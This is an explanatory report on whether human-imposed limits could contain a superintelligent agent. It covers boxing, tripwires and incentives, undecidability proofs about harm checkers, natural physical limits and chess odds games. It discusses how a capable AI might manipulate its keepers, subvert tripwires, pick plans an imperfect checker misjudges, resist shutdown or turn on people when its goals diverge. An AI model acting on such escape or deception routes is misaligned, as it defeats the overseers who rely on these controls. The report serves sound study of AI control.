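# Would human limits hold a much more intelligent agent, and do differing goals persist whatever its intelligence?

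## The two claims and what they assume

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about what would happen if somebody built one, and two claims keep coming up. One is that a superintelligent agent could easily get around any limit people set. The other is that greater intelligence does not by itself remove conflicts between the goals of different agents.

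The first claim is mostly about ability and the second is about goals, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the other. The two are easy to confuse because people who imagine a machine outwitting its keepers have usually already assumed that it wants to, while those who imagine a peaceful one have usually assumed that intelligence brings good will.

### The terms

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An accountant who finds the cheapest lawful way to run a hospital and one who hides a smuggler's profits may be equally intelligent in this sense. Bostrom deliberately leaves out wisdom and kindness, which everyday speech sometimes includes, because he wants to predict what a system would do, and a system can be very powerful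 without meeting any moral standard.

Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes a later phrase of Bostrom's, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A pocket calculator fails this test because it beats people only at arithmetic. The phrase describes something more like a colleague who knows more law than the firm's best lawyer and also reads a client's mood better than its best salesman. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Superintelligence in this sense includes the ability to outfight humanity, so a good part of the first claim becomes true by definition. This report uses Bostrom's cognitive definition,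 which leaves open how far skill at thinking turns into power over people.

An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about outcomes. It "wants" an outcome if its choices steer toward that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because that helps with something else. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her brother, the visit is her final goal (or something close to it) and the ticket is an instrumental one. If he turns up at her door, she no longer needs the ticket. An agent can have an instrumental goal without feeling any urge to pursue it. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people have good reason to do although nobody has a drive to do it.

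Two agents have a conflict of goals whenever they cannot both have all they want. Two neighbours who both want the one parking space outside their building have such a conflict, even if they settle it for years by taking turns. It becomes open conflict when one of them resorts to costly fighting, sabotage or coercion, such as letting down the other's tyres.

### Two ways to hold an agent back

A human-imposed limit is a restriction that people place on an agent. It may be physical, informational, legal or economic, or built into the agent's goals. The overseer is the person, institution or system that sets the limit and checks that the agent keeps to it. Natural limits come from physics, mathematics or missing information, and they hold for every agent without anyone having to enforce them.

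Human-imposed limits are usually sorted into two classes, following Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: capability control, which restricts what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Bostrom regards controlling a superintelligence as an exceptionally hard version of a familiar problem. John Danaher, in a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), illustrates that problem with a buyer who has no time to view houses and hires someone to do it. The hired person wants the fee, will never live in the house, and knows things the buyer does not, such as how many houses he visited. Companies have the same problem with their managers and address it with oversight or by paying them in company shares.

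Capability control has four main forms.

- **Boxing** narrows the channels between the AI and the world. Overseers might take away its actuators and shield it against radio, or cut its contact with people down to a text line on which it may answer only yes or no. Bostrom's main doubt concerns the people at the other end of the line, whom a clever system might manipulate. A tight box also makes the AI less useful, which gives its sponsors a reason to loosen it.
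- **Incentives** arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays.
- **Stunting** means slow hardware, little memory or a narrow diet of data. If developers stunt the AI too much, they have an ordinary piece of software; if they stunt it too little, it overcomes the handicap. A narrow diet may also be richer than it looks, since a capable mind could infer a good deal from facts about peptide chemistry alone.
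- **Tripwires** shut the project down when a monitor detects an attempted breach, a sudden new ability or a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing. The AI might subvert them in a way nobody foresaw. Developers might also lose patience with alarms that keep stopping their work.

Bostrom's most detailed example is of the incentive method. Designers build an AI whose final goal is to collect secret number sequences, which people keep in a safe place and will destroy if the AI tries to seize them. The first sequence gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Everything after the next reward is worth about a hundredth of that reward, so the AI has very little to gain from a long scheme that puts the next one at risk. Bostrom reckons that the AI will always cooperate if misbehaving always carries at least a 2% risk of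 losing the next sequence and cooperating keeps the risk below 1%. He still doubts that this is safe, because the AI might come to distrust the people who hold the rewards and take precautions against them.

Alfonseca and colleagues also list four forms of motivation selection. Direct specification writes ethical rules into the program, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Domesticity teaches the AI to behave within certain constraints. Indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out better moral rules than its makers could write down. Augmentation adds intelligence to a system that is already benign, such as a human brain.

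Danaher's blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) describes capability control as meant to keep people safe whatever the AI's motivations might be. A dieter who padlocks the fridge is using capability control on himself, and it fails if he can pick the lock. If he could lose his taste for cake, he would need no padlock, and his skill with locks would not matter. Motivation selection is attractive because, where it succeeds, greater ability in the agent no longer threatens the limit. Where it fails, the overseer has a capable agent with the wrong goals and perhaps no capability control to restrain it.

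Incentives are hard to place in this scheme. Danaher finds the label confusing because the method seems to overlap with motivation selection. His concern is reasonable, since the example of the number-collecting AI works only if somebody has first given the AI the goal of collecting numbers.

### The first claim, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument that a superintelligent agent will get around a given limit needs four premises:

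1. The agent wants something that the limit blocks.
2. A way round the limit exists.
3. The agent can find it.
4. The agent can carry it out before people respond.

A teenager under curfew gets to a party only if there is one she wants to go to, the bathroom window opens, she thinks of using it, and she is down the street before her parents wake.

Only premise 1 is about goals, and it must mean that the agent wants the blocked thing enough to accept what it might lose or risk by pursuing it. Premises 3 and 4 are about ability, though premise 4 compares the agent's ability with how fast and how well people react. Premise 2 is about the world. Intelligence helps an agent find an existing way to get the blocked thing, and may help it create new ways by persuading a guard or inventing a tool, but it cannot provide a way that physics or mathematics rules out.

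Bostrom's methods match the premises fairly well. Boxing is meant to make premise 2 false, stunting is meant to make premise 3 false, and tripwires are meant to make premise 4 false by speeding up the response. Motivation selection and incentives both target premise 1, which is another sign that incentives are in the wrong class.

The claim that a superintelligence could get around any limit depends on premises 2 to 4 and requires no assumption about its goals. The claim that it will do so also depends on premise 1. Because both claims cover "any limit", premises 2 to 4 must hold for every limit that people might devise, including several at once. A weaker claim, that a superintelligence could get around most of the limits people would in practice bother to set, is far easier to defend and nearly as worrying.

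### One claim, two opposite conclusions

Pessimists take the claim to show that limits cannot protect us. If the agent can always find a way out, safety depends entirely on its goals, or on nobody building it. MIRI states the conclusion starkly, saying that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Its argument depends on the agent's goals as well as its ability. MIRI's key points include that AI capabilities will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. The remedy MIRI proposes, an aggressive policy response, is also a human-imposed limit, but it binds the developers before the agent exists.

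Optimists also assume that a much more intelligent agent could get around any obstacle, but they conclude that it could presumably get around people without hurting them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI with goals unlike ours would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. It argues mainly from history, where species and human groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements short of catastrophe. *A critique of MIRI's The Problem*, on the forum LessWrong, adds that people build fences rather than kill every large animal, and that a superintelligence would have more elegant options. Some optimists go further and suppose that it would leave.

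The second claim is the reply to this. A more capable agent has more means to choose from, both gentle and harsh, and its choice depends on what it wants and what it would have to give up for each option. The fence, for example, spares the animal's life but takes its land, and the animal had no say in where the fence went. Similarly, "containment without elimination", one of the gentler options in the critique, would be a peaceful outcome in which people had lost. Bostrom makes a related point about an AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate with people as long as this yields more digits, but it will stop when circumstances change so that destroying people would yield more.

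None of this shows that the agent would fight. The house buyer and the man she hired want different things, and usually both come away satisfied. But the second claim does mean that optimists can't conclude "we would be all right" just from "it could get what it wants peacefully". They also need a premise about the agent's goals or the downsides of fighting, which its ability doesn't supply.

### Where the claims came from, and who holds them

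The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, and of the "intelligence explosion" that might follow once machines could improve machines. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, addressed containment with a role-playing experiment, which he used to argue that a boxed AI might persuade its human keeper to release it. Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the second claim its standard form, the orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that machines should treat human choices as evidence about what their goals ought to be, which is a kind of motivation selection.

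Experts still disagree. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded broad agreement that the systems of that time posed no significant risk of loss of control. For future systems, some experts considered such a loss implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it improbable but grave enough to deserve attention. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects personal guesses at the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, September 2026) quotes the MIT professor Max Tegmark, who put the chance of losing control within a few decades "way above 50%" if the race to build such systems goes on unchecked. The sceptics in the same piece,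 Melanie Mitchell and Darrell West, doubted that superintelligence is near, but someone can hold that view about timing and still accept both claims.

The best attempt to explain the spread is a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses, which fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they think talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

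| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers (mean, 1–5) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
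| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These figures need careful handling. The clusters are correlations between answers, and Field does not say how many experts belong to each. Only 9.3% of the sample were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests seven people. The published percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 rather than 111. People who already cared about the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

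Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Only 21% of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well (the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it). The term refers to the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Causation could also run the other way, with worried people reading more about the risks. When Field gave his respondents short texts on AI, several of them warnings, their opinions barely changed, which counts against the idea that they had simply not met the arguments.

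"Tools without their own goals" contradicts premise 1, while "we can always turn AIs off" implies that the agent could not act before people respond, or could not act at all. Safety researchers and the academics differ slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but greatly on whether we can always turn AIs off. This suggests, from only seven people, that the professions disagree less about what goals advanced AIs will have than about whether human limits will hold them. Field did not ask whether greater intelligence would change an agent's goals, so his survey does not measure expert opinion on the second claim.

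## What mathematics and physics rule out, for the overseer and for the agent

Alfonseca and colleagues give a mathematical version of the claim that human limits could not hold a superintelligence. They argue that "total containment" is impossible in principle because no overseer could have a method that always tells harmful programs from harmless ones. If they are right, the overseer has no guarantee of containment, even if the agent does nothing clever. Their proof is short and sound, but it shows less than their title suggests, and mathematics and physics limit the agent as well.

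### The halting problem

A program that counts to ten will halt, but one that counts upward until it finds the largest whole number will run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for any program and input, whether the program will halt. Running the program can show that it halts, but not that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

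In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. In the usual argument, we assume that a perfect halting checker exists and write a program that first runs the checker on a copy of itself. If the checker returns "halts", the program loops for ever. If it returns "runs for ever", the program stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

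Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases. For example, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually halt is undecidable, but it is easy to see that a program that only counts to ten will halt.

### From halting to harm

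Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm in a few steps.

1. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone while it runs.
3. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, carries out some action that harms people.
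4. HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. If T runs for ever, the harmful action never comes.
5. Run the harm checker on HaltHarm. If it returns "harmful", T halts on I, and if it returns "harmless", T never halts.
6. This works for every T and every I, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm checker.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how much such a checker would have to work out. In 1742 Christian Goldbach proposed that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and generations of mathematicians have failed to prove it. Let T test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds an exception. HaltHarm will then hurt people only if Goldbach was wrong. A perfect harm checker would have to settle his conjecture, along with every other question that anyone can phrase as a search for a counterexample. The program itself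 is not intelligent and needs perhaps a dozen lines of code.

Alfonseca and colleagues connect harm to containment by calling a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when acting would harm people and otherwise lets it act. Their controller runs the harm checker and then blocks or allows the program, so without a harm checker no controller can work for every machine. They apply the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program an ordinary computer can, that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world, and that at least one action available to it harms people.

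Boxing aims to make that last assumption false. If the overseer had removed every means of doing harm, "harmless" would be the right answer for every program, and a checker could simply return it each time. Bostrom's worry about the people at the other end of the text channel is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build such a box, but it is unrelated to computability.

### Does the proof cover intelligent machines?

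Alfonseca and colleagues also draw on a more general result, Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can correctly sort all programs by a property of what they compute, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived, since "displays superintelligence" looks like a property of this kind.

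The physicist Matthew Fox disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He points out that Rice's theorem covers only which outputs a machine gives for which inputs, not how it produces them. For example, some machines have exactly twelve internal states and others don't, yet anyone can check by counting. Fox then argues that the traits people care about depend partly on how a machine works. He thinks we would have been slower to call ChatGPT intelligent if it had taken a year over every reply. A self-driving bus that has one second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car is not moral if it deliberates for ten. And a machine might write a secret into its memory and then erase it, so that an observer could read the secret even though the machine never output it. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem cannot show these traits to be undecidable.

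Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but this helps the overseer little. He accepts that harm is undecidable as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, and they proved this directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem. The same method also seems to show that containment is undecidable on Fox's own definition, which forbids a machine to leak secrets either in its output or while it works. A program could run another program T on an input I, keep its notes in a code that reveals no secret, and then output a secret if T finishes. It would leak if and only if T halts. The condition about how the machine works doesn't help a checker, which must still determine whether the output leaks a secret. Fox also expects containment to be undecidable, but because a contained machine might persuade someone to reprogram it.

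His remarks about time are more useful. The halting problem does not arise for a machine that must answer by a fixed deadline, because the machine always stops. An overseer can therefore find out what it will output on a given input by running it in isolation until the deadline.

### What an overseer can do without a perfect checker

By definition, containment requires the overseer to block everything harmful and allow everything harmless. The proof shows only that no overseer can always do both. An overseer who refuses every program she cannot verify will never let a harmful one through, but she will also refuse many harmless ones.

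Alfonseca and colleagues consider something close to this and reject it. Engineers can prove that certain programs behave correctly, and do so for safety-critical jobs such as train scheduling, but the methods work only on very restricted classes of programs and inputs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within such restrictions. This may well be true, but it is a judgement about how useful a checkable machine would be, which the theorem does not address.

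Melo, Máximo and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They too prove that no verifier can tell, for every AI model, whether its outputs will always be acceptable. But they note that the problem comes from requiring the verifier to work for every model. Engineers could build an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction if they started from a few components they had proved safe and combined them only in ways that preserve safety.

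Their simplest design puts a judge between the model and the world. The judge is a program that takes an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Whenever it rejects an output, the system substitutes a harmless dummy, so the system never emits anything the judge would reject, whatever happens inside the model. This works for any model that always finishes. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. An agent that calls such a network in a loop may not, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops it after a set number of steps.

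The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and the paper acknowledges that writing one is the main difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also approve a series of acceptable steps whose combined result is unacceptable, as when an employee steals a fortune in sums too small to need a second signature. These problems come from the difficulty of knowing what we want and foreseeing consequences, so they would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

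The theorem still matters for real computers, even though they are finite. A machine with finite memory must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and loop, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. Deciding it is impractical, however, because a memory of one million bits has 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible states and, as Melo and colleagues point out, the computer that did the checking would have to be far bigger than the one it checked.

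The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use as a comparison, is a better guide to the practical difficulty. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. People can still solve the problem for a particular size, but the method has to become more complicated without limit as the programs grow. In 2021 the case of five internal states was still open, with about 40 machines that nobody had proved to run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled it with a computer-checkable proof. This is slow progress for such a tiny machine, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably infer that a superintelligent machine would be far harder to inspect. But programs written to be checkable may be much easier to check than their size suggests.

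The remaining option is to accept some error. Alfonseca and colleagues write that an overseer would at best face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Their 2016 preprint called containment impossible, and the journal version narrowed the claim to "total" containment. This change matters a great deal because few overseers of anything have ever had total containment.

Antivirus companies have worked under a similar limit for decades. Fred Cohen, an American computer scientist, proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without also flagging some harmless programs. His proof used a virus that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it. Antivirus software is still worth having, although it gets some cases wrong. It recognises known viruses by their code and watches for suspicious behaviour. Many firms also let their computers run only programs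 from an approved list. If a virus still gets in, they wipe the machine and restore its files.

The comparison is more reassuring about the theorem than about superintelligence. Suppose a checker passes one harmful plan in a million. If harmful plans turn up at random, the chance that any of a thousand gets past the checker is about 0.1%. But an agent that can work out which plan the checker will misjudge needs to submit only that one, so the average error rate is of little use to the overseer. Intelligence plays no part in the proof, but it affects whether an imperfect checker is good enough. The overseer also needs to know whether she could recover from a mistake, as the firm with the infected computer can.

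### Yampolskiy's wider case, and the replies

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks a human overseer could not fully control a much more intelligent agent. Undecidability is one part of his case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He starts with the burden of proof, saying that everybody who works on controlling advanced AI assumes the problem has a solution, but nobody has published a proof or even a rigorous argument that it does. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, but he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people who could handle that could handle anything easier. He argues that the best we can hope for in that case is "safer AI", never AI that is 100% safe, and he does not think safety can be partial where human survival is at stake.

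Yampolskiy adds a dilemma about what control would mean. When a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, the car might brake at once in the middle of the motorway, pull over at the first safe place, or infer that he wants a toilet and drive to the next services. It might also take him to the gym without any order, because it has concluded that he needs the exercise. As the car relies more on its own judgement, a foolish order can do less harm, but the passenger is less in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that neither arrangement offers both control and safety, because people in control may give contradictory or malicious orders, while a machine in control leaves people at its mercy.

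Control can be shared, but the dilemma assumes that one party has it and the other lacks it. Anti-lock brakes override the driver's foot for a fraction of a second and leave the steering to him, and hardly anyone would say that the car had taken over. An AI might likewise refuse certain orders while people kept the power to switch it off. Yampolskiy is right that human control is not the same as safety, but this is also true of cars and armies, and it is no evidence that a superintelligence would get past the limits people set. He also quotes an argument about all AI systems taken together: even if somebody built one that was provably safe, somebody else could remove its safety features or build another without them. That is a serious problem, but it comes from what other people might do, so it is no evidence that a superintelligence would get past those limits either.

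Yampolskiy quotes several of his opponents fairly and at length. Yudkowsky, though a pessimist himself, objects that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every conceivable design, so a single working design would refute it. He also distinguishes impossibility proved from stated axioms from "I can't see any way to do that". Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, argues that past failure is weak evidence of impossibility, because researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it has no solution. He adds that a proof of impossibility would itself be useful, since it would help everyone agree not to build the thing. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter point out that we get to choose the machine's goals. Similarly, in a passage Fox quotes, Stuart Russell says that "we would be toast" if we had to control a superintelligent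 machine from outer space, but that we are the ones writing the program. Fox worries that this advantage is shrinking, because developers understand so little of what goes on inside their most advanced systems.

Yampolskiy's argument from the burden of proof seems to me to establish less than he wants. Nobody has shown that control is possible, which is a reason for caution, perhaps a great deal of it, but does not show that control is impossible. Aircraft and vaccines are not 100% safe either. Yampolskiy would reply that no plane crash kills everybody, and that does justify a much stricter standard for AI. But a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is still far better than one in ten, and treating safety as all or nothing ignores that difference.

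His argument is stronger if the risk recurs. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years. But if overseers could halve the risk every year, the total would stay below 0.2% forever. Which case we face depends on whether overseers improve faster than the agents they oversee, and we can't learn that from any theorem about arbitrary programs.

### Natural limits on the agent

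The agent can't solve the halting problem either. Fox is confident that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can compute. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer.) The limit on computation depends on the physical Church–Turing thesis, a well-supported conjecture that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical process can compute. Quantum computers would do some computations faster, but they couldn't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

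A superintelligence therefore couldn't write the perfect harm checker either. It also couldn't have a method for deciding whether any given program it might build as its successor would keep its goals. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that an AI that switches on a more powerful AI has a control problem of its own. Like the human overseer, it could avoid this problem by building only successors that it knows how to check.

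Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give a fuller list of limits in *From AGI to ASI*, which examines how AI might develop beyond the human level. They set a higher standard for superintelligence than Bostrom does: roughly, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They say that even such a system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and would face six kinds of limit.

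No signal travels faster than light, so an agent with computers on opposite sides of the Earth would need about a fifteenth of a second to send a message between them. An agent whose hardware was all on Mars would need at least about six minutes to react to anything on Earth, even when the planets were closest. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy.

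Real time limits how fast anyone can learn from experiments, because the processes being studied take time. Anyone who wants to know whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years must wait five years, unless they can simulate the patients accurately enough. Genewein and colleagues doubt that every system can be simulated that accurately, and mention the weather, living organisms, economies and societies. An agent could still run many trials at once and learn more from each, so it might need fewer rounds of waiting than we do.

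Physics also limits how an agent can manipulate matter. Some logically possible arrangements need more space or energy than anyone has, and even the feasible ones take time and materials to build. For example, a superintelligence might design a better power station in an afternoon, but building it would take longer because concrete needs time to set.

The available evidence limits what any agent can infer, however intelligent, though a clever agent can often infer a lot from a little. Theorists describe this limit with AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives more weight to the simpler ones. On average over all computable worlds, its way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes, but it still has to wait for data. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so real agents can approach this limit but not reach it.

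### Forecasting a chaotic system

Missing information can strongly limit prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the outcome. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. If the first measurement is off by e, the forecast after t days is off by e × 2<sup>t/2</sup>. The forecast becomes useless once this error passes some tolerance E, which happens after 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(E/e) days.

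If a superintelligence invented instruments 1,000 times more precise, e would be divided by 1,000, and the forecast would gain 2 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) days. Since 1,000 is about ten doublings, that is about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20. To extend the forecast by a whole year, the agent would need measurements about 10<sup>55</sup> times more precise, which better engineering could not achieve. The gains in the real atmosphere are probably smaller, because very small errors tend to grow faster than large ones.

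The agent may not need the forecast, however. Someone who can act on a system and keep observing it can often steer it without a long forecast. A cyclist can't predict her wobbles half a minute ahead, but she stays upright by correcting each one as it comes. Averages may also be predictable where details are not. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day next July, but the month will almost certainly be warmer than January. No agent could get round a limit if the only way to do so required knowing next year's weather to the day, but few of the limits that people set are like that.

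### Hard problems with good-enough answers

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires. For many important problems, every known method that always finds the exact answer can take extremely long as the problem grows. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion possible tours, and each additional city multiplies that number. Some methods avoid trying every tour, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case.

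These bounds concern the worst case, as Genewein and colleagues stress, and approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computing. In the salesman's problem, for example, a computer can quickly find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network can't be longer than the best tour, because deleting one leg from the best tour leaves a network that connects every city. The salesman can then follow the whole network, using each road twice, but skip any city he has already visited by going straight to the next new one. If the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour, his tour is at most twice as long as the best one. Better methods usually come within a few per cent. A haulage firm would save little more fuel with the best tour, and an agent looking for a way round a limit may likewise need only a nearly optimal plan.

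An overseer can look for tasks where a nearly correct answer is worthless. For example, a guess that gets 127 of the 128 digits of an encryption key right decrypts nothing. Encryption is a human-imposed limit that relies on a natural one, and a more intelligent agent may have no faster way to break a good cipher than anyone else. But nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are hard to break. A proof that some cases of a problem are hard wouldn't be enough, because nearly all of a cipher's keys must be hard to find. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results from AI systems includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take in the worst case. Even if those refutations fail, a superintelligence would be good at testing assumptions of this kind. The agent could also try to get the key from the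 person who holds it.

### How high the ceiling is

Natural limits certainly exist, but it is harder to say where they lie. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their list of limits settles very little. They say it doesn't establish whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They do think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together.

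Landauer's principle gives a rough idea of how far a machine could exceed the human brain in computation. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a one-gigawatt power station could power up to about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> erasures a second. Fox cites an estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Even if each operation erased a million bits, the power station could support the equivalent of about 300,000 brains. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, today's computers come nowhere near the limit, and a count of operations doesn't measure intelligence, but Landauer's principle doesn't suggest a limit just above human intelligence.

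Models of runaway growth support the same conclusion, with less certainty. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what could happen if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. If capability A grows at a rate of kA<sup>2</sup>, for instance, it reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(kA<sub>0</sub>), where A<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. Ord doubts that anybody in the field literally expects this. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model must break down earlier, when growth meets some limit that the equation leaves out. But capability might level off many orders of magnitude above its starting level, and the model could be a good guide until then.

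People usually base limits on the abilities they expect, rather than on the laws of physics. They build a fence as high as they think the animal can jump, and design audits to catch the kinds of fraud that accountants have thought of. Whether such a limit holds a much more intelligent agent depends on how far what mathematics and physics allow exceeds human abilities, and on how much of that range the agent could actually use, which takes resources and people's cooperation as well as intelligence. An overseer can know that no agent can forecast the weather a year ahead and still not know whether this agent can persuade a guard to open the door.

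## How large a handicap superior skill can overcome: the evidence from chess

Chess players of very different strength often make the game more even by giving odds. The stronger player removes one or more of her own pieces before the first move, and they then play by the normal rules. At "knight odds" she starts without a knight, and at "queen odds" without her queen, the most powerful piece on the board.

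Odds games, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, are a rare chance to measure skill against resources. Chess ratings measure the players' skill, and the same handicap can be tested again and again. In a war or a business rivalry, nobody can say exactly how much cleverer one side is, or rerun the contest with a slightly smaller army. Volunteers around the open-source project Leela Chess Zero have built programs specifically for odds games. By December 2025 these programs had played over a million games on the free website Lichess, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*.

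### Ratings and expected scores

The Elo rating puts players on a scale where the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated d points below her opponent can expect this score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>d/400</sup>)

If d is 0, her expected score is 1/2. If d is 400, it is 1/11, or about nine points from a hundred games. Once the gap is large, every further 400 points divides her expected score by about ten. An international master is usually rated around 2400 and a grandmaster 2500 or more. The best human players reach about 2850 and the best programs about 3500.

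The formula also gives ratings from results. A player's performance rating is the rating at which her expected score would equal her actual score. If she gives odds, it is the rating of the opponent she would be expected to score evenly against at those odds.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 the blogger titotal played Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at various odds, and described the games in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. For this gap of 2,449 points, the Elo formula predicts that on level terms he would score about one point in 10<sup>2,449/400</sup>, or about 1.3 million, games, although the formula is not very reliable across so large a gap.

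| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game he tried |
| A rook | About 20 games before his first draw, and 30 more before his first win |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| The queen | Lost only 1 game in 10 |

He tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped him much less than an extra queen because rooks start in the corner and usually come into play late. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

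titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight hardly matter because the amateur will lose. titotal replied that he could beat something better than any grandmaster if he had an extra queen.

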